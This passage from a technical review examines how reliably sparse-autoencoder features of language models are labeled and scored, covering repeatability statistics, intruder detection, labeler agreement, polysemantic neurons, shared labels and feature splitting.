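Rewording a label had fairly little effect on scores, except in fuzzing. Detection scores were also consistent when the explainer changed, with an ICC of 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus, so features that scored well with Gemini's labels mostly scored well with GPT-4o mini's. But the reported lifts imply that the two explainers' top-ten lists shared only one feature for Pythia and three for Apertus. Ties are a likely reason. Each detection score came from ten active and ten inactive passages, so it could only change in steps of 0.05. Many features must therefore have had the same score, and the choice of which ones made the top ten was partly arbitrary.

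Drawing new passages reduced repeatability far more. The ICC of simulation scores across draws was close to zero for both models, so a feature's score in one draw did not predict its score in the next. One Pythia feature received almost the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score was 0.73 in one draw, −0.01 in another and −0.18 in a third, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the label hardly changed, the difference must come mainly from the passages used to test it, as van der Ben and colleagues also conclude. They found that labels generally stay similar even when scores change a lot. The repeatability of scores therefore has to be checked even when a pipeline keeps producing the same label.

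A score can also stay similar while the label changes. The explainer described one Apertus feature as headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributions of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. All four labels had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Each label fits the corpus it came from, but a researcher who used only one corpus would have seen one well-scored label and no sign of the other three.

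Chance variation in individual features can't fully explain the differences between draws. Over about 240 Pythia features, the average simulation score was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth. If the variation were independent across features, averaging over so many would leave differences of only a few hundredths. The averages for Apertus also rose and fell in the same order, from 0.46 in the third draw to −0.13 in the fifth, and the purity averages followed matching patterns in the two models. Something that affected all features in a draw, perhaps the way the test texts were chosen, probably changed as well. The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shared shift as unreliability, even though it would leave the ranking of features intact. But the rankings were unstable too, since the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than random lists would, with lifts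 of 0.82 and 0.97.

Fuzzing did poorly no matter what changed, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on it alone. But their fuzzing scores averaged 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance and far below the median of 0.76 that Paulo and colleagues got. When scores are barely above chance, most of the differences between features will be noise, so we should expect a low ICC. The problem may lie more with their version of fuzzing than with the method.

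### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Reporting only average scores can hide large changes in the scores of individual features. If one feature's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while another's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, their average stays at 0.7, but a researcher who studies only the better feature will pick a different one. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the corpus, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, and its average simulation score between 0.57 and 0.71. Yet the ICCs were only 0.15 for detection and 0.03 for simulation, and the top-ten lists for simulation shared less than one feature on average. Such changes matter for steering experiments and case studies, which depend on the choice of particular features.

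Some of the variation between corpora probably reflects real differences in how features activate. For one Pythia feature, the explainer's label was about bacteria and infection when it was given passages from the Pile, and about computer viruses when it was given program code. Both labels may be right, since the feature seems to cover both senses of infection. A feature can also be specific to one kind of text, so it should score differently in other text, or be untestable there because no passages activate it. In the experiment, 258 Pythia features had at least one activating passage in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia.

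Specialization is a weaker explanation when two corpora are alike. The Pile and C4 both contain a lot of general web text, but van der Ben and colleagues report that the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than expected by chance even between these two. Changing the corpus also means using new passages, so part of the apparent effect of the corpus is probably the same noise that appears between draws.

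Unreliable scores also make it hard to compare types of sparse autoencoder, which is one of the main uses of such scores. In seven of the eight combinations of score and model, van der Ben and colleagues attribute at most 3 percent of the variance to the type of autoencoder. In simulation scores for Pythia, the largest gap between types was 0.15, but a new draw could change the average for a single dictionary by 0.65. Someone who tested two dictionaries on one draw each could easily rank them wrongly.

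The exception was detection on Apertus, where dictionary type accounted for 15 percent of the variance (11 percent in the paper's main text). One dictionary averaged 0.70 and the other two 0.62, while new draws changed the average by less than 0.01. Detection scores could therefore be used to distinguish these dictionaries, though they were a poor guide to which of the dictionaries' features were best. The percentages are approximate because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices.

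Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking the stability of such scores before interpreting them. Researchers repeat the scoring several times and vary only one factor, by default the draw. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of its top features is at least 2. None of the four scores passes on either model when the draw varies, because every ICC in those rows of the table is below 0.5. Detection passes on both models when the explainer varies.

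The lift requirement is lenient, since one shared feature out of ten can be enough to meet it. Van der Ben and colleagues also want papers to report the corpus, the number of example passages and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the exact explainer, and at least one measure of stability.

Averaging over several draws would help some scores. If the errors in different draws are independent, an ICC of $r$ for one draw becomes

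$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

for the average of $m$ draws. With five draws, detection on Pythia would go from 0.18 to 0.52, just enough to pass. On Apertus it would only go from 0.07 to 0.28. A score with an ICC of zero stays at zero however many draws we average.

These experiments used only one layer of each model and two small commercial explainers. They also kept the scorer fixed, so they don't test the effect of changing it. GPT-4o mini's labels scored about as well as Gemini Flash's own, so there is no sign that Gemini favored its own wording. Its own paraphrases may still have been easier for it to score. When GPT-4o mini reworded the labels for Pythia instead, the ICC of purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, though the ICC of detection rose slightly.

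### Intruder detection

Testing features without labels avoids the noise that comes from writing them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words. Their test, intruder detection, gives a rater five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The rater has to pick the intruder, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. For the fermentation feature described earlier, the passages might be about bread dough, beer, kimchi, a sourdough starter and a train to Leeds, and a rater could pick out the train without thinking of the word "fermentation".

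Paulo and Belrose tested features of SmolLM2, an open model with 135 million parameters, and did the human ratings themselves. Over 105 features, the human raters found the intruder 64 percent of the time, or 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and about one in seven scored below 30 percent. The correlations between raters were:

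| Raters | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 40 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and each of these two people | 40 | 0.86 and 0.69 |
| People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 105 | 0.83 |
| People and Gemini Flash 2.0 | 105 | 0.80 |
| People and QwQ 32B | 105 | 0.78 |
| People and Llama 3.1 70B | 105 | 0.76 |
| People and Llama 3.1 8B | 105 | 0.52 |

All the models except the smallest agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The result for Claude also seems robust to the choice of features, since an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), found a correlation of 0.84 on 56 features.

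The correlation of 0.87 is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.93 for 40 features. Each of the two people also saw only three to five sets of passages per feature. If they had seen different sets, chance should have made their scores differ more, so they probably saw the same ones. In that case, the correlation measures how similarly two people judge the same passages, but not whether a feature would get the same score with new passages.

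These correlations compare scores for how easy a feature is to recognize. Two raters could find every intruder and still describe the feature differently or put it in different categories. A correlation also ignores any constant difference between raters, and people scored most features higher than Claude did. Raters may sometimes find the intruder without recognizing the feature, because the test highlights activating tokens in the other examples but random tokens in the intruder, which can look out of place. This effect can't be large for every feature, or fewer would have scored close to chance.

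In a variation on the test, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different part of the activation range. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The Arabic feature described earlier is therefore not the only one whose strong and weak activations differ. If a feature only marked whether something was present, its strong and weak examples should look alike.

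Human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing and only 0.48 with detection. This is hard to square with the finding that fuzzing is unreliable under all conditions. If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation between them can't exceed

$$\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their reliabilities. A fuzzing score with a reliability of 0.3 could have a correlation of at most 0.55 with anything else. A correlation of 0.77 requires a reliability of at least 0.59. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per feature, while van der Ben and colleagues worked with about ten activating passages, so the amount of testing may explain much of the difference. A reliability figure applies to a particular version of a test and not to every test with the same name.

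Detection, by contrast, was the most stable score overall in one study but agreed least with human raters in the other, so the most repeatable score isn't necessarily the best. Fuzzing has an advantage in this comparison because it highlights tokens the same way intruder detection does, which may account for part of its correlation with human raters.

### Agreement on categories

When two labelers sort features into categories, we can simply count how often they agree. But they would sometimes agree even if they chose at random, and more often if a few categories are very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

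$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of features on which the labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeler uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, studied whether language models see connections between unrelated facts. To find out what changes inside a model when a prompt warns it against this, they had experts sort its features into categories. Two experts agreed on 84.2 percent of the features, with a kappa of 0.79. We can rearrange the formula to find the chance agreement:

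$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.842 - 0.79}{1 - 0.79} \approx 0.25$$

Two people choosing at random among four equally common categories would still agree 25 percent of the time. The experts' agreement was about four-fifths of the way from 25 percent to 100 percent, which is good by most standards.

When a category is rare, two labelers can have high overall agreement and still disagree seriously about which features belong in it. If two labelers each mark 30 of the same 1,000 features as "safety", but only ten of these are the same, they agree on 960 features, or 96 percent. Chance alone would produce 94.2 percent agreement, because both answer "not safety" for 97 percent of features. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31. Anyone who draws conclusions about safety features therefore needs the agreement for that category.

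*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports agreement by category. It studies which features of a language model best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 read the 20 tokens that most activate each feature, with a little context, and sorted the features into five categories: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other. Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 features, 100 from each category. Kappa was 0.81 overall. It was highest for syntactic features (0.83), such as one for relative pronouns, and lowest for "other" (0.58), the category for features with no consistent pattern.

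The paper reports an overall disagreement of 14 percent, but it is unclear whether this is between the two students or between them and GPT-4. A table comparing GPT-4's categories with human judgments shows 78.6 percent agreement, which implies 21 percent disagreement rather than 14. GPT-4's five categories are equally common in this sample, so chance agreement is 20 percent and kappa is 0.73, which is still fairly high.

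The low agreement on "other" matters in a study that counts features per category, because every feature that a labeler moves out of "other" adds to another category's total. Of the 100 features that GPT-4 put in "other", the human judgments moved 38 to one of the four real categories. They also moved into "other" 38 of the 400 features for which GPT-4 had found a pattern. So the labelers disagreed most about whether a feature had a recognizable meaning at all.

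### Anchoring and shared bias

The experts in the study by Mai and colleagues could see GPT-4o's suggestions when they chose their categories. GPT-4o had based these suggestions on the text that activated each feature and on the task the researchers were studying. Seeing the suggestions may have pulled the experts' judgments towards them, an effect called anchoring. Because both experts saw the same suggestions, anchoring would make them agree more often even if the suggestions were wrong.

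A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose both experts accept GPT-4o's suggestion for the same 60 percent of the features, judge the other 40 percent for themselves, and agree on 60 percent of those. They then agree on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84 percent of all features. With chance agreement at 25 percent, kappa is 0.79, the same as the reported value. If they had judged every feature for themselves and agreed on 60 percent, kappa would have been 0.47. There is no evidence that the real experts worked this way, and they also had the activating text to go on, but the reported figure can't rule it out. Researchers could measure the effect by having some experts choose categories before seeing any suggestions and comparing their agreement with that of experts who see the suggestions first.

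Models may also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers, because they learn from much of the same text. If a feature responds to the word "sorry", two models that associate apologies with refusals might both put it in a safety category, even if the feature is just as active in letters about late parcels. When Guo and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus relabel some features, it agreed closely with GPT-4, but they point out that such checks can't rule out a blind spot shared by the models involved. Adding more models of the same kind would help little, because they could agree on a wrong label as closely as on a correct one.

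Two labelers who choose different categories for a feature can't both be right, so disagreement limits how accurate they can be. If they agree on 84.2 percent of features, their average accuracy is at most 92.1 percent, which is the 84.2 percent plus half of the rest. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since they could be wrong about every feature on which they agree.

*Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can give consistent but inaccurate answers. The models read descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and answered questions about 115 characteristics, such as whether people danced or how much psychological discomfort was involved. Four of the models answered each question ten times. When at least 91 percent of the repeats gave the same answer, that answer matched the expert's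 only 81 percent of the time. About 84 percent of the expert's answers were "absent", so a labeler who always wrote "absent" would have done slightly better.

The models also disagreed with one another. On six kinds of synchronized behavior, such as singing or marching together, the average kappa between models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 between human coders. The human coders agreed on 89 percent of cases, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance because most of these behaviors are absent from most rituals. Their kappa was 0.92 for synchronized singing and 0.25 for a vaguer category of other rhythmic movements. The human coders tended to miss behaviors, while most of the models tended to report behaviors that weren't there.

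Two of the seven models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the weakest of them marked nearly every behavior as present, which must have lowered the average agreement. Stronger models would probably agree more. The texts, with a median length of 653 words, were also much longer than the passages feature labelers usually read.

Even so, the human results suggest that agreement depends heavily on how clearly a category is defined. The features that Guo and colleagues classified as syntactic respond to words like "who" and "which", which a labeler can check by looking at the text. To put a feature under "deception" or "instruction following", a labeler has to infer what it is for from a few passages, which is closer to judging how much discomfort a ritual caused. A kappa of 0.83 for syntactic features is therefore little reason to expect similar agreement on capabilities.

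## Features with several meanings and labels shared by several features

Two labelers can agree on the right category for a feature only if one category fits it. Some features are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a single label or category covers only part of their activity. Several features can also share the same label, which is called a descriptive collision, and then we can't tell from the label which feature a researcher means.

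### How many meanings a feature has

Whether a feature is polysemantic depends on what we count as one concept. Suppose a feature is active only on text about dogs or cats. It has two meanings if our list of concepts has separate entries for dogs and cats, but one if the list has only "household pets". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore defines a feature as monosemantic only relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

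Using a broader word doesn't always solve the problem. "Household pets" implies that the feature is also active on hamsters and goldfish, and if it isn't, "dogs and cats" is the better label. But "and" can also join unrelated things. "Dogs and tax returns" could be an accurate label for a feature and get a high purity score from FADE, so high purity does not show that a feature has only one meaning.

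The taxonomy determines how much detail matters when we sort features into categories. A feature that responds to both dogs and cats fits entirely within a category for animals. A feature with several meanings complicates the count only when those meanings belong in different categories.

Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. Suppose 90 percent of the passages that activate it are about Los Angeles. If the explainer receives 20 of these passages at random, there is a 12 percent chance ($0.9^{20}$) that none of them mentions Socrates. If it receives only top-activating examples, and Los Angeles always produces the stronger activations, none of them will mention Socrates. The explainer then writes "Los Angeles", a labeler puts the feature under geography, and the feature's activity on Socrates also counts as geography.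 If Socrates produced the stronger activations, the labeler would put the same feature under philosophy.

A label can score well even if it misses one of the feature's meanings. In a detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive texts, about ten of the active texts would mention Socrates. A scorer using the label "Los Angeles" would miss those ten and get the rest right, so the label would score 0.95. Zhang and Wang describe a worse case, in which the feature is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens and the test uses random text. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing no active tokens, and a scorer could then get a perfect result with any label by always answering "inactive". Balanced samples prevent this, but a missing meaning still lowers the score only in proportion to how common it is.

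One remedy is to give a feature more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for features that need it, and adds a polysemanticity score that measures how well the descriptions capture distinct concepts. In its benchmarks, PRISM produced more accurate descriptions than existing methods. SAGE, the agent-based method described earlier, also keeps several explanations if they pass its tests. These methods still need examples of every meaning, and they help with categories only if the taxonomy lets a feature belong to several. For example, a study could count the feature above as nine-tenths geography and one-tenth philosophy.

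### The most active features

An average over all features can hide problems in the few that are most active. To find these, Zhang and Wang compute each feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input $x$:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation. If three features are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is its average over many inputs. The dictionaries examined had between about 4,000 and 131,000 features, but the ten most frequently active ones typically supplied 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and more than 30 percent in some dictionaries.

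Zhang and Wang's measure, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), samples features separately from each quarter of the dominance ranking. An explainer writes an explanation of each feature from examples that strongly activate it. In each question, a scorer receives the explanation and three texts, one each from the lowest, middle and highest part of the feature's activation range, and must rank them by activation. The feature's score is the share of questions with a completely correct ranking, so random guessing would score about 17 percent (one in six).

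Testing whether an explanation ranks activations correctly can reveal errors that yes-or-no predictions miss. For 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct explanation with one that swapped medium and high activations. DAME gave the correct explanation the higher score for all 80, while scores that consider only whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 28,000 features from over 600 sparse autoencoders. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 percent on average, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and 35 percent of the autoencoders didn't show it. It also varied with the type of autoencoder. For BatchTopK, scores rose from 61.5 percent in the most dominant quarter to 69.9 percent in the least dominant. For Gated and JumpReLU, the most dominant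 features scored slightly higher than the rest. Zhang and Wang suspect that their settings left too many features active in these two types. On artificial data, JumpReLU's dominant features did score much lower than the others.

A low DAME score may mean that a feature has several meanings or that the explainer described a single meaning badly. Zhang and Wang therefore trained 210 dictionaries on artificial data with known concepts, so that they could directly measure how far each feature's activity stayed within one concept. The most dominant features did worse on this measure too, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole effect. This fits with Delisle and Tan's finding that label scores were much lower for the features whose removal most damaged a model's predictions. However, dominance measures only a share of activation, and a very active feature doesn't necessarily have a large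 effect on the output.

The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, which means they change the model's state in similar ways. Features in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some redundant features divide a concept between them by context, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". The first was active in 316 places and the second in 57, and they shared only seven. Yet when Zhang and Wang added either feature's direction to the model's state in places where both were inactive, the logit of the same next token, "aim", rose by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). Labels based on the activating text would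 describe two kinds of words, while labels based on the output would describe nearly the same effect. This is a single example, but in a broader analysis, 21.5 percent of redundant pairs were active in largely separate places.

### The case for labeling neurons

Researchers adopted dictionaries because neurons seemed too polysemantic to label. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake, which would mean that researchers could label neurons directly. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and also worked on OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2's neurons. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and about 7 percent have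 two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

Part of the disagreement with earlier work is about what counts as one meaning. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. Whether we call the neuron polysemantic or monosemantic could then depend on whether our concepts are only cats and cars or also include V shapes.

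Definitions explain only part of the difference. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. In the retrained model's last layer, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes the original's hard-to-interpret neurons to poor learning in its deep layers, rather than to a shortage of neurons that forced it to pack unrelated concepts together.

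Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to neurons that gradually extend their meaning during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many meanings it has, but the number still matters to someone sorting neurons into categories, because "iy" belongs under spelling and "do it yourself" probably under home improvement. Cammarata also warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

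In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this dependence on the observer. They trace which other neurons drive a neuron and which use its output, and group its activations by role rather than grouping the activating texts by topic. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Using written descriptions, a language model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison, as the tests with near misses showed. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a small sample of activating text could easily miss.

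Looking at the output can also make a neuron seem simpler. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to output "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics have little in common, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both. Its automatic description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. A labeler who relied on activating text might have to choose between security and religion, and either label would miss that the neuron promotes "John".

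In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still respond to Socrates in one text and Los Angeles in another, contributing only one concept each time but leaving a labeler with two meanings to describe. The result is therefore consistent with earlier observations that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, but it suggests that those observations made neurons look more confusing than they are.

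Researchers also don't know how many neurons they would have to read. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

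The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so that is about 4,600 neurons per layer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token at the layer they covered, though their reconstructions were far from complete. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they use neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behavior. So neurons may be practical for explaining particular behaviors, even if a full account of one token would be very long. These counts don't measure how many meanings a neuron has. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90 percent claim.

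Some researchers doubt that the essay changes much. Media Monitor reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting models to compress many concepts into the residual stream but not into the neurons. If she is right, individual neurons could have fairly clear meanings, but researchers would still need something like a dictionary to read the residual stream, where many of them train sparse autoencoders.

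### One label for 101 features

A feature with a single clear meaning can still share its label with many others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, examines labels that other researchers wrote by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. The paper describes the data as 470 features from one model and 277 from the other with one duplicate, which doesn't add up to 722, so the percentages may be slightly off.

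The paper reports an average of 3.07 features per label. This understates the problem for someone who starts from a feature, because the average counts each label once, however many features share it. A randomly chosen feature's label belongs to at least 20 features on average, based on the 15 most common labels alone.

To measure how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to, McCann uses the mutual information between features and labels. Let $N$ be the number of features and $n_a$ the number that carry label $a$. The information, in bits, is

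$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The left-hand term is the information needed to identify one feature among $N$, and the sum is the uncertainty that remains once we know its label. Suppose there are eight features, four with the same label and four with labels of their own. Identifying a feature takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The label identifies the feature half the time and otherwise leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 1 bit, so the labels provide 2 of the 3 bits.

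The labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify one of the 722 features, or 70 percent. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features. A claim that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" could refer to any of 101 features, and the researchers' notes show that these differ. Some were active in algebra or scientific text, one was active in several languages, and others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

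These numbers overstate the problem for someone who studies a single dictionary. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the two models, so anyone who knows the layer and component as well as the label has far fewer features to choose from. But labels also repeat within one place, where ten features had the label "she" and nine had "he". Most of the sample's common labels concern singular and plural forms, so we should also expect more repetition than among features chosen at random.

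Shared labels distort category counts less than features with several meanings do, since all 101 features labeled "plural nouns" would be counted under grammar anyway. They matter more when a researcher picks a feature by its label to steer or monitor a model. Detection scores don't help with this choice, since McCann's proof shows that they can't distinguish two features that have the same label and are active on the same test texts. Two features probably rarely match this exactly, but a high score for "plural nouns" still doesn't show that the label fits one feature better than the other 100.

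McCann proposes discrimination scoring to test this. For a feature $f$ with label $E$, we find the $k$ other features whose activity overlaps most with that of $f$. For each such neighbor $g$, we collect texts $t^+$ that activate $f$ but not $g$, and texts $t^-$ that activate $g$ but not $f$. A language model $J$ then estimates from the label how likely each text is to activate the feature:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+,E) > J(t^-,E)\big)$$

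If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the model's choices are no better than chance, and the score is about 0.5. A label that distinguishes the two features scores closer to 1. With eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each neighbor, the procedure takes about 32 times as much compute as detection.

The choice of neighbors matters, as McCann acknowledges. The features for "the" and for possessives are almost never active in the same place, so neither would be among the other's closest neighbors, even if both were labeled "determiners". The same applies to two "plural nouns" features, one for algebra and one for cooking. Comparing features that share a label would find these cases.

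McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. The penalty is crude because someone could avoid it by adding a meaningless word to each label. It also lowers the scores of accurate labels when a dictionary really does contain duplicates. The paper includes no new scoring experiments, so neither proposal has results from a real dictionary yet.

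### Collisions among machine labels

McCann expects machine labeling to give several features the same label at least as often as human labeling does, and probably more often. The explainer is given fewer activations than the human labelers were, and if developers select for detection scores, it isn't rewarded for distinguishing similar features. McCann did not test this, but a study of another subject provides some evidence.

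Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for features of Gemma 3 that distinguish good summaries of news articles from bad ones. They looked up the features on Neuronpedia, where a small Gemini model had written descriptions from top-activating examples. Of the 140 features, 113 had a description, and there were 111 distinct descriptions among them. Only "numbers and currency" and "three" occurred twice.

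By McCann's formula, these descriptions provide 99.5 percent of the information needed to identify a feature. A smaller sample will contain fewer shared labels, but comparing pairs corrects for this. Two features chosen at random have the same label about 0.03 percent of the time in this sample, compared with at least 2.7 percent in the human-labeled data. The prediction fails badly on this sample when labels are compared by exact wording.

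However, descriptions with different wording can mean much the same thing. Haldar and colleagues found that 36 of the features had descriptions about numbers or quantities, 21 about code or markup, and six about greetings. Treating the descriptions within each group as equivalent, and the other 50 as distinct, would lower the information from 99.5 to about 62 percent, below the 70 percent for the human labels. But this would merge some descriptions that clearly differ, such as "python code" and "html structure". The true figure depends on which differences in wording we think matter, just as the number of meanings a feature has depends on what we count as one concept.

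The two samples also differ in more than who wrote the labels. Haldar and colleagues used one dictionary and selected features for a particular task. They recorded activations at the last token before the model gives its score, where one would expect features for numbers. The human labelers worked across many layers and may have deliberately reused phrases to keep their labels consistent, while an explainer usually writes each description without seeing the others. A fair test would have people and models label the same features, then check whether each label identifies its own feature.

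A label that no other feature shares may also miss what a feature does in the setting we care about. Haldar and colleagues chose these features because they tracked experts' ratings of summaries, but only 13 percent of the entries in their lists had descriptions that matched keywords for summary quality, and most of those matches were accidental. They point out that a feature associated with numerals on web text may also help predict summary quality when the model acts as a judge. The feature would then have a second meaning that could not be found by sampling web text.

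### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

The number of features that represent a concept depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, as with the base64 features described earlier. Suppose a small dictionary has 20 features, including one for refusing harmful requests. A larger dictionary for the same model replaces it with five, for refusals about weapons, drugs, malware, fraud and self-harm, and leaves the other 19 unchanged:

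| Category | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 features (10%) | 6 features (25%) |
| Code | 8 features (40%) | 8 features (33%) |
| Language | 10 features (50%) | 10 features (42%) |

The share of safety features has risen from 10 to 25 percent, and the shares for code and language have fallen, although the model hasn't changed. A researcher who used the small dictionary for one model and the larger one for another might conclude that the second model has much stronger safety mechanisms.

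Weighting each feature by its dominance would help in this case. If exactly one of the five narrow features is active wherever the broad one was, and with the same strength, the five together have the same share of the activation as the broad one had. But the result would depend mostly on the dominant features, whose labels tend to be slightly less predictive.

In absorption, a broad feature stays at zero in cases that its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The feature mentioned earlier, for women's names other than Lily, is an example. The penalty on activity in sparse autoencoder training favors such features. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as $u + v$, where $u$ is a direction for women's names and $v$ is a direction for what is specific to Lily. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. If a separate feature represents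 each direction, both have an activation of 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature with the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors the single feature, provided that the general one stays at zero for Lily.

A "harmful requests" feature could fail to activate on requests about nerve gas if another feature represents both the harm and the chemistry. An explainer given the second feature's examples might label it "organophosphates", and a labeler might then put it under science. The safety category would then leave out part of how the model represents harmful requests, even though both labels fit their examples.

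Splitting and absorption raise the question of whether any dictionary is the correct one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether dictionaries are unique (the same in every training run), complete (with no necessary features missing) and atomic (made of features that can't be divided further). They compared dictionaries of different sizes by combining their features, a method called stitching. They also trained meta-SAEs, sparse autoencoders that break down another dictionary's feature directions into smaller parts. Zhang and Wang summarize the results as evidence against all three properties.

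Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features if their training starts from different random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. According to Zhang and Wang's summary, Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that only 30 percent of features were shared across seeds. Most features in one dictionary would then have no close match in the other, so more careful labeling wouldn't make the list of features reproducible.

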